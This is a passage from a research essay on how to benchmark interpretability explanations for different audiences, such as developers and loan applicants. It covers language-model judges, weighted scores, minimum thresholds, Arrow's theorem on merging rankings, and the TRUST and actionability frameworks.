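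The validation also does not test whether the simulated developer rates explanations like a developer, or the simulated end user like someone without technical training. The researchers only compared the language model's average rating across all four roles with the average of all 48 people. A language model assigned the end-user role still has technical knowledge of SHAP scores, so its low ratings may reflect a general assumption about what laypeople find difficult.

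The ratings also depend on which language model gives them. The researchers repeated them with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Claude's ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.80 for simplicity but at only 0.39 for whether an explanation gives enough information. On overall interpretability, the correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was practically zero.

None of the personas was an auditor, a regulator or a person contesting a decision. The closest is the end user, who is told to decide "whether to trust and use the result". A rejected applicant has no such choice, because the bank has already used the result. The actionability question is also about how much the explanation would help someone who uses the prediction to make a decision, which describes the bank employee better than the customer.

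### A reversal judged by language models

*Who Are You Explaining To?* shows a clear reversal. The August 2026 study tested a system that writes separate explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists, comparing its texts with those of simpler systems for 208 predictions about diabetes or stroke. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1) each ranked 14 texts per prediction, once for each audience.

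The researchers turned the rankings into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that text *i* beats text *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

An average text scores 0, and a text that scores 1 would beat an average one about 73% of the time. The system's version for patients scored 6.27 when the judges ranked the texts for patients, the highest of the 14, but −4.88 when they ranked the same texts for data scientists. The top text for data scientists scored 6.07 and came from a single prompt telling the model Qwen to write for that audience. The three judges agreed closely on both rankings but much less on the ranking for clinicians.

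This passes the test for a reversal if language models can stand in for the readers, but there is reason to doubt that here. The models acting as judges could match each of the system's texts to its intended audience, so they may have marked a patient text down for data scientists simply because it looked like a patient text. The study also surveyed 15 people, five in each group. Clinicians agreed more strongly than laypeople that the explanation increased their trust (4.1 against 3.0 out of 5), but each group read only the versions meant for it, so the survey cannot confirm the reversal.

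The reversal was also in the presentation, not the interpretability method, since all 14 texts explained the same SHAP scores. A benchmark could therefore rank methods once and adapt the winner's output for each audience, but the versions here differed in substance as well as style. The patient texts left out the patient's recorded values and moved things a patient can change, such as weight, further up the list. Another language model recovered the correct direction of influence for about 70% of the inputs in the patient texts, compared with 100% in the data scientists' texts. Some of this shortfall may come from omissions rather than mistakes in the patient texts.

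These omissions may suit a patient who wants a readable account, but they would harm someone who wants to contest a decision. In the loan example, a version written like the patient texts would have left out the incorrect figure for the applicant's debts. The patient texts ranked first for patients in general, but a patient with an error in their medical record might be better off with the data scientists' version.

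The study by Truss and colleagues used real readers and found no reversal, but it does not contradict this one because it made a different comparison. Truss and colleagues added text to a chart, so experienced readers still had the chart and could ignore the text. The patient version replaces the numbers, so a data scientist loses them. Audiences may therefore disagree more about what to leave out than about extra help.

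### How to test for a reversal with people

None of these studies had two real audiences use the same two explanation methods to make the same decision. A study could do this by giving developers and loan applicants a set of loan refusals, explained by method A or method B, and asking which refusals rest on wrong data. The researchers would know the right answers, so they could score the responses without relying on ratings.

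The study would need more people than most of the studies above. Suppose A's true advantage among developers is half a standard deviation, and B's advantage among applicants is the same. If each person uses only one method, the researchers need about 86 people for every combination of audience and method to have a 90% chance of detecting the advantage in each audience. Two audiences would require 344 people, and the chance of detecting both advantages would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9). All four audiences would require 688 people, including 172 regulators, who would be hard to find.

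The study would need far fewer people if everyone used both methods, on different cases. About 44 per audience would be enough if people's scores with the two methods had a correlation of 0.5. But people may learn from the first method how to spot wrong data and do better with the second, so half should start with A and half with B.

Giving everyone the same task also has a drawback, because developers do not normally search a stranger's loan file for mistakes. The researchers could instead give each audience its usual task. A reversal would still show that one ranking cannot serve both audiences, but not whether the readers or the tasks had caused it. In either version, language models could first screen many pairs of methods, as Chen and colleagues did with their trained stand-ins, so that the scarce regulators and auditors see only the pairs most likely to swap ranks.

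## Splitting and weighting the scores

Once a study has measured how well each method serves each audience, someone has to decide whether to publish one ranking or several. A single ranking requires weighting each quality of an explanation by how much it matters, and the four audiences are unlikely to agree on the weights.

### A weighted score for each audience

Suppose a benchmark gives every method a mark on several criteria. An audience's score for a method *M* is then a weighted sum of the marks:

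*U*<sub>a</sub>(*M*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>ak</sub> × *s*<sub>k</sub>(*M*)

Here *s*<sub>k</sub>(*M*) is the method's mark on criterion *k*, and *w*<sub>ak</sub> is the weight that audience *a* gives to that criterion. Each audience's weights add up to 1. Method A beats method B for audience *a* if

Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>ak</sub> × (*s*<sub>k</sub>(A) − *s*<sub>k</sub>(B)) > 0

and A beats B for all audiences only if this sum is positive under every audience's weights.

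The table shows scores out of 10 for three invented methods. The developer gives faithfulness a weight of 0.8, and comprehensibility and actionability 0.1 each. A person affected by a decision gives faithfulness 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. The last column uses the average of the two sets of weights, which is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Method | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Actionability | Developer's score | Affected person's score | Averaged weights |
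|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 5.75 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 6.75 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 6.25 |

A's marks minus B's are 4, −7 and −5. Under the developer's weights, the differences add up to 3.2 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 2.0, so A wins. Under the affected person's weights, they add up to 0.8 − 2.8 − 2.0 = −4.0, so B wins. The order reverses even though both readers accept every mark in the table. With averaged weights, B comes first, and a developer who followed that ranking would pick the method that suits them least.

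A designer who doesn't know the weights can safely rank one method above another only if it does better on every criterion. None of these three methods does that.

The averaged result is also fragile. If auditors and regulators shared the developer's weights, the average weight for faithfulness across the four audiences would be 0.65, and A would beat B by 6.7 to 6.2. A would also win, by 10.25 to 9.25, if the designers marked faithfulness out of 20 instead of 10 and forgot to adjust the weights.

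### Minimum scores

A weighted sum lets one quality make up for the lack of another. The affected person's weights treat one point of comprehensibility as worth two points of faithfulness. An explanation that got 0 for faithfulness and 10 for each of the other two criteria would score 8.0 and beat all three methods, even though its clear, practical account of why the bank refused the loan was entirely made up. No applicant would want that, so the weighted sum must misdescribe what applicants care about, at least at the extremes.

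A minimum score prevents this. If every method must score at least 6 for faithfulness, B drops out, and with averaged weights C beats A by 6.25 to 5.75. Neither reader had ranked C first. Without the minimum, no mixture of their weights would put C first on its own, because A leads when faithfulness has a weight above 0.6, B leads below that, and all three methods tie at exactly 0.6.

C therefore wins only because of where the limit is set. With a limit of 5 or less, B would still win, and with a limit above 7, only A would qualify. Whoever sets the limit can choose the winner, so the limit needs a justification that doesn't depend on the entries. One possible limit is the level of faithfulness below which people make worse decisions with an explanation than without one.

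### Who would set the weights

SAEBench's designers did not combine their metrics into one score, partly because any weights would be arbitrary. Weights are less arbitrary if they come from the people who will use the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) made an early case for this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, a critique of language model leaderboards. They borrow the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. A typical leaderboard rewards only a higher rank in accuracy, while users also care about a model's size, speed, energy use and fairness. If the best model on a task is 92% accurate and a simple one is 81% accurate, the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build a light model that reaches 85%, even if many users would prefer it.

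Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures on resource use as well as accuracy, and to let users set their own weights and filter out models that don't meet a minimum standard. They also suggest a separate leaderboard for each type of user. Researchers would estimate the weights for each one by asking those users what they would pay for an improvement or by recording which models they use.

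Neither way of estimating weights works well for loan applicants. The bank chooses the explanation method, so a record of the methods in use would show the bank's preferences. What applicants would pay depends on how much money they have. A consumer organisation or an ombudsman could set weights on their behalf, but it would need evidence of what helps applicants. Several of the studies above found that people's ratings did not reliably reflect what they had understood.

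Others have since built on the idea of adjustable rankings. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) combines benchmark results using voting rules and users' preferences. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking largely reflects what programmers like. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users give more weight to the topics they care about, and ten practitioners tried it. The study suggests that the tool makes rankings easier to question, but it did not test whether people end up with better models.

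Adjustable weights suit people who choose a method, such as developers and auditors. A personalized ranking of methods doesn't help a bank's applicants, because the bank chooses which explanation they receive.

Adjustable weights also create a technical problem if the test data are secret. Each score reveals a little about the data, so a developer who can request scores under many different weights can learn more and tune a method to the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) defines a trustworthy leaderboard as one where, with high probability, every score reported for the best entry so far is within a fixed margin of the true value. This must hold even when people choose each new entry and set of weights based on all the earlier answers.

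### Merging rankings instead of scores

A benchmark could avoid weights by using only each audience's ranking of the methods. Suppose a developer ranks three methods A, B, C, an auditor ranks them B, C, A, and a regulator ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no overall ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for merging rankings can meet all five of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains in terms of voters:

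- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the merged ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Rules that award points for each place break the fourth condition. In the worked example, the developer's order is A, C, B and the affected person's is B, C, A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, all three methods get 2 points. Now suppose A's inventor enters method D, a copy of A with a lower faithfulness mark of 8.5. The developer's order becomes A, D, C, B and the affected person's becomes B, C, A, D. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A gets 4 points, B and C get 3 each, and D gets 2. Adding D, which both readers rank below A, has turned a three-way tie into a win for A.

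Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every conceivable combination of rankings, so a merged ranking may still be possible if the real rankings are compatible. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested this on a benchmark of language models in 57 subjects, treating each metric as a voter. Majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case when all three metrics measured accuracy, and in 81% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Criteria for four different audiences probably resemble the mixed metrics more than the accuracy-only ones.

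Where the full ranking fails, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for one option that beats every other or, if there is none, a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 only an overall winner, and 18 only a shortlist. A shortlist of interpretability methods might be more accurate than a ranking, and a developer or a bank could choose from it according to their own needs.

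The theorem also applies only to rankings, so it does not cover benchmarks that average numerical scores, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. But numerical scores help only if they can be compared between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's scores have their own scale. Adding scores requires a point to be worth the same to everyone, while counting how many people fall below a limit requires only that the limit mean the same for everyone.

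Another option is to choose the method whose least satisfied audience has the highest score, which requires satisfaction to be comparable across audiences. In the worked example, the lowest scores are 3.8 for A, 5.7 for B and 5.8 for C, so C wins without any minimum for faithfulness. However, C beats B by only 0.1, and that gap is between a developer's score and an applicant's.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes a related proposal that, however many top places a reader looks at, no large group of users should prefer a lower-ranked model to every model in those places. The averaged weights gave the order B, C, A, which puts the developer's favourite last. The order B, A, C would put each reader's favourite in the top two.

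Rankings based on average scores are also unstable. Zhang and Hardt made changes that should not matter, such as adding random labels to a task, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. Across 18 benchmarks for language and vision models, the overall ranking changed more when the individual tasks ranked the models more differently. A benchmark for four audiences would include such differences by design.

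The rule for combining scores also affects how easy it is to cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. The median across 4,507 models was 13 tasks when the benchmark averaged the scores, and 22 when it ranked models by how often they beat others. But without ties, the second rule gives the same order as awarding points for each place, so developers can exploit it using the trick with the inferior copy.

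### Four designs compared

| Design | What it needs | Who sets weights or limits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted total | Marks on a common scale | Usually the designers | Hides reversals, and lets a clear but false explanation win |
| Separate scores by audience | Readers and tasks from every audience | Each audience, or someone acting for it | Samples are small, and some audiences may go untested |
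| Minimum scores | A limit with a reason behind it | A regulator or standards body | The limit may decide the winner |
| Shared faithfulness test, then a test for each audience | A faithfulness test that suits every unit of explanation | Designers set the first test, audiences the others | Rewriting for an audience can make a faithful explanation false |

In the worked example, A and C would pass a shared faithfulness test with a threshold of 6, but B, the affected person's favourite, would fail. The developer would then choose A, and the affected person would choose C, which scores 5.8 for them against A's 3.8. Whether losing B harms the affected person depends on what B gets wrong. If B misstates which debts the bank counted, they are better off without it.

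A shared test is hard to build because it would have to cover different kinds of explanation. Researchers can check a circuit, a counterfactual or a description of a behaviour by running the model, but a 70% pass rate for one does not mean the same as a 70% pass rate for another. The audiences could more easily share a rule that claims must be falsifiable than a single score.

The benchmark should also test explanations after any rewriting. In the study of explanations for patients and data scientists, a reader of the patient texts could correctly identify the direction of influence for only about 70% of the inputs. Testing only the SHAP scores behind those texts would not have revealed this problem.

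### TRUST: five tiers of evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading methods by the kind of evidence behind them. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers that demand progressively stronger evidence:

1. *Foundations.* The model predicts well, the explanation reflects its logic, and the content is relevant to a particular reader and task.
2. *Expert review.* Independent experts check the explanations, preferably without knowing which are real findings and which are decoys. The format must be familiar enough for them to check a useful number.
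3. *Shared meaning.* Explanations stay stable under small changes, and different readers understand them in the same way. "Bias", for instance, can mean a systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator.
4. *Transfer.* The method works on dozens of datasets, and finds the right answer in tests where researchers already know it.
5. *New results.* The explanation suggests an experiment or intervention, and the outcome confirms its value.

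The main example is the iterative random forest (iRF), which biologists have used to find genes that act together. The method trains a random forest several times, each time favouring the inputs that mattered most in the previous round. It then finds inputs that often appear together on paths through the forest's decision trees, and keeps the combinations that recur when it resamples the data. The result is a short logical rule, such as that an outcome is likely when one input is high and another is low.

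In a study of an inherited heart disease, cardiovascular biologists reviewed the genes and gene pairs that the method proposed, mixed with lower-ranked and random ones, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of five suggestions. In fruit flies, published experiments supported 16 of 20 proposed pairs.

Sanchez and Yu compare iRF with three other methods:

| Method | What it finds | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
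|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRF | Inputs that act together | Robust | Partial | Robust | Partial | Robust |
| CD-T | Circuits in a language model | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
| SPEX | Words that act together | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial | Unaddressed |
| GCT | Concepts that activate a brain region | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |

The grades demonstrate the framework but don't test it independently, because experience with iRF inspired the framework and Yu helped develop all four methods. The evidence for iRF's top grade is also weaker than it looks. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%, and the fruit-fly pairs count towards both the second and fifth tiers, although the experiments on them had already been published and were not new.

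The table gives one grade per tier for all readers. The "robust" grade for iRF's shared meaning is based on agreement among biologists. In a case about scoring prostate cancer from pathology reports, the readers are urologists, patients and hospital administrators. CD-T loses marks there because its circuits of attention heads are "ambiguous to non-technical stakeholders". A developer repairing the same model might find the circuits clear and grade CD-T higher. Since the first tier already requires a named reader and task, an assessor could fill in a separate set of grades for each audience.

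The tiers do not work as minimum scores either, because a method can reach a high tier and still do less well at a lower one. GCT is "robust" at the fifth tier but only "partial" at the first. It uses a language model to summarise the phrases that activate a brain region, and Sanchez and Yu warn that the summary may oversimplify or invent things.

In TRUST, Sanchez and Yu argue that an explanation is irrelevant to contesting a decision if it describes the model but leaves out the values behind it. A list of factors, for example, does not help an applicant who objects to the bank using one of them. But none of their four cases involves a person contesting a decision, so it is unclear what evidence would earn a good grade for that purpose.

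### Actionability and its audiences

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what people do with it. They call a piece of work actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve some goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. Their table of audiences, slightly shortened here, matches each one to an action and an output:

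| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to change behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning; refine their workflow | Explanations in terms of their own field |
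| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in plain terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | System-level summaries |

The tests depend on the action. If developers want to change a model, Orgad and colleagues would compare the method with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, as well as with other interpretability methods. This standard is demanding, because prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods at steering language models on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark they cite. The change should also leave unrelated behaviour alone. For people who use a model's output, the main test is whether the explanation helps them make better or faster decisions. For policy, it is whether the method makes oversight practical and cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing a model's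 deployment. Orgad and colleagues give no formula for the policy test, and it would be hard to score on a leaderboard.

The table shows a weakness in the worked example, which gave each method one mark for actionability. A list of attention heads might deserve a 9 from a developer who plans to edit the model and a 1 from an applicant. If so, the marks depend on the audience as well as the weights, and the formula becomes

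*U*<sub>a</sub>(*M*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>ak</sub> × *s*<sub>ak</sub>(*M*)

Evaluators have to measure actionability and comprehensibility separately for each audience, so letting users adjust the weights on a common set of scores is not enough. Of the three criteria, only faithfulness could reasonably keep the same score for everyone.

No row covers a person who has been refused a loan. The closest is the end user, who, unlike an applicant, can override the output. Orgad and colleagues discuss research on helping people get a better result next time, but they treat it as a separate field and extend the idea of actionability towards improving models. Their definition would still cover a valid challenge that someone made only because of the explanation.

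Scoring every method on actionability could also discourage basic research. Orgad and colleagues cite the computer scientist David Bau, who argues that nobody can yet know which techniques will be useful. They reply that researchers should keep track of actionability without requiring it of every paper. That is easier with a separate score than with a weighted total, because a weighted total would rank an exploratory method lower for having no application yet.

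### The case against splitting

Separate scores make it harder to tell whether the field is improving. If a new method helps developers but confuses applicants, four rankings don't show whether it is better overall. Up to four methods can also rank first, and a company can advertise whichever ranking it tops.

Splitting the scores by audience also requires more participants. By the earlier estimate of 86 people for each combination of audience and method, a study of five methods needs 430 people for one audience and 1,720 for four. If the budget is fixed, each audience's sample shrinks instead. If 400 people try a method and about half succeed at the task, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If those 400 are split into four audiences of 100, the margin is about 10 points for each audience, and about 14 points for the difference between two methods within an audience.

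Small samples can produce reversals that are not real. If two methods are equally good for all four groups, chance decides which comes first on each group's list. All four lists then agree only one time in eight, so a reader would see a reversal the other seven times.

Splitting chatbot rankings by topic quickly leaves little data for each model. When Jung and colleagues divided their votes into 400 topics, an average topic had about 340 votes, and each of the 53 models appeared in only about 13 of them. The more finely they divided the data, the more often two models' score ranges overlapped.

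In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 under Elo, a rating formula from chess, and 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers take this as strong evidence that overall rankings fail most individuals. But the users submitted an average of only 59 prompts each, or about six comparisons per model. A ranking based on so little data would be noisy even for someone who agreed with the majority, and the gap between two formulas applied to the same votes suggests that much of the disagreement with the overall ranking is noise.

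The hardest objection to answer is that separate lists could neglect audiences with no budget. Developers have money, staff and automatic tests, so their list would fill up first. Applicants do not commission benchmarks, and researchers rarely test explanations on people. Method A's inventors could enter only the developers' list, come first, and never find out that applicants would give the method 2 for comprehensibility. A single total with a compulsory mark for comprehensibility would at least lower the method's score.

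Separate lists could have the same effect if the organisers refused to publish any score until a method had been through every audience's tests. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar argument about energy use and model size, which they think few developers will report unless leaderboards require it. But this rule would exclude many tools that are useful to developers, such as methods for finding circuits, because no applicant could use their output. It would also make entry expensive for small research groups. A cheaper rule would be to print "not tested with applicants" beside the developers' score, so that a bank would not mistake a high score for evidence that the method works for its customers.
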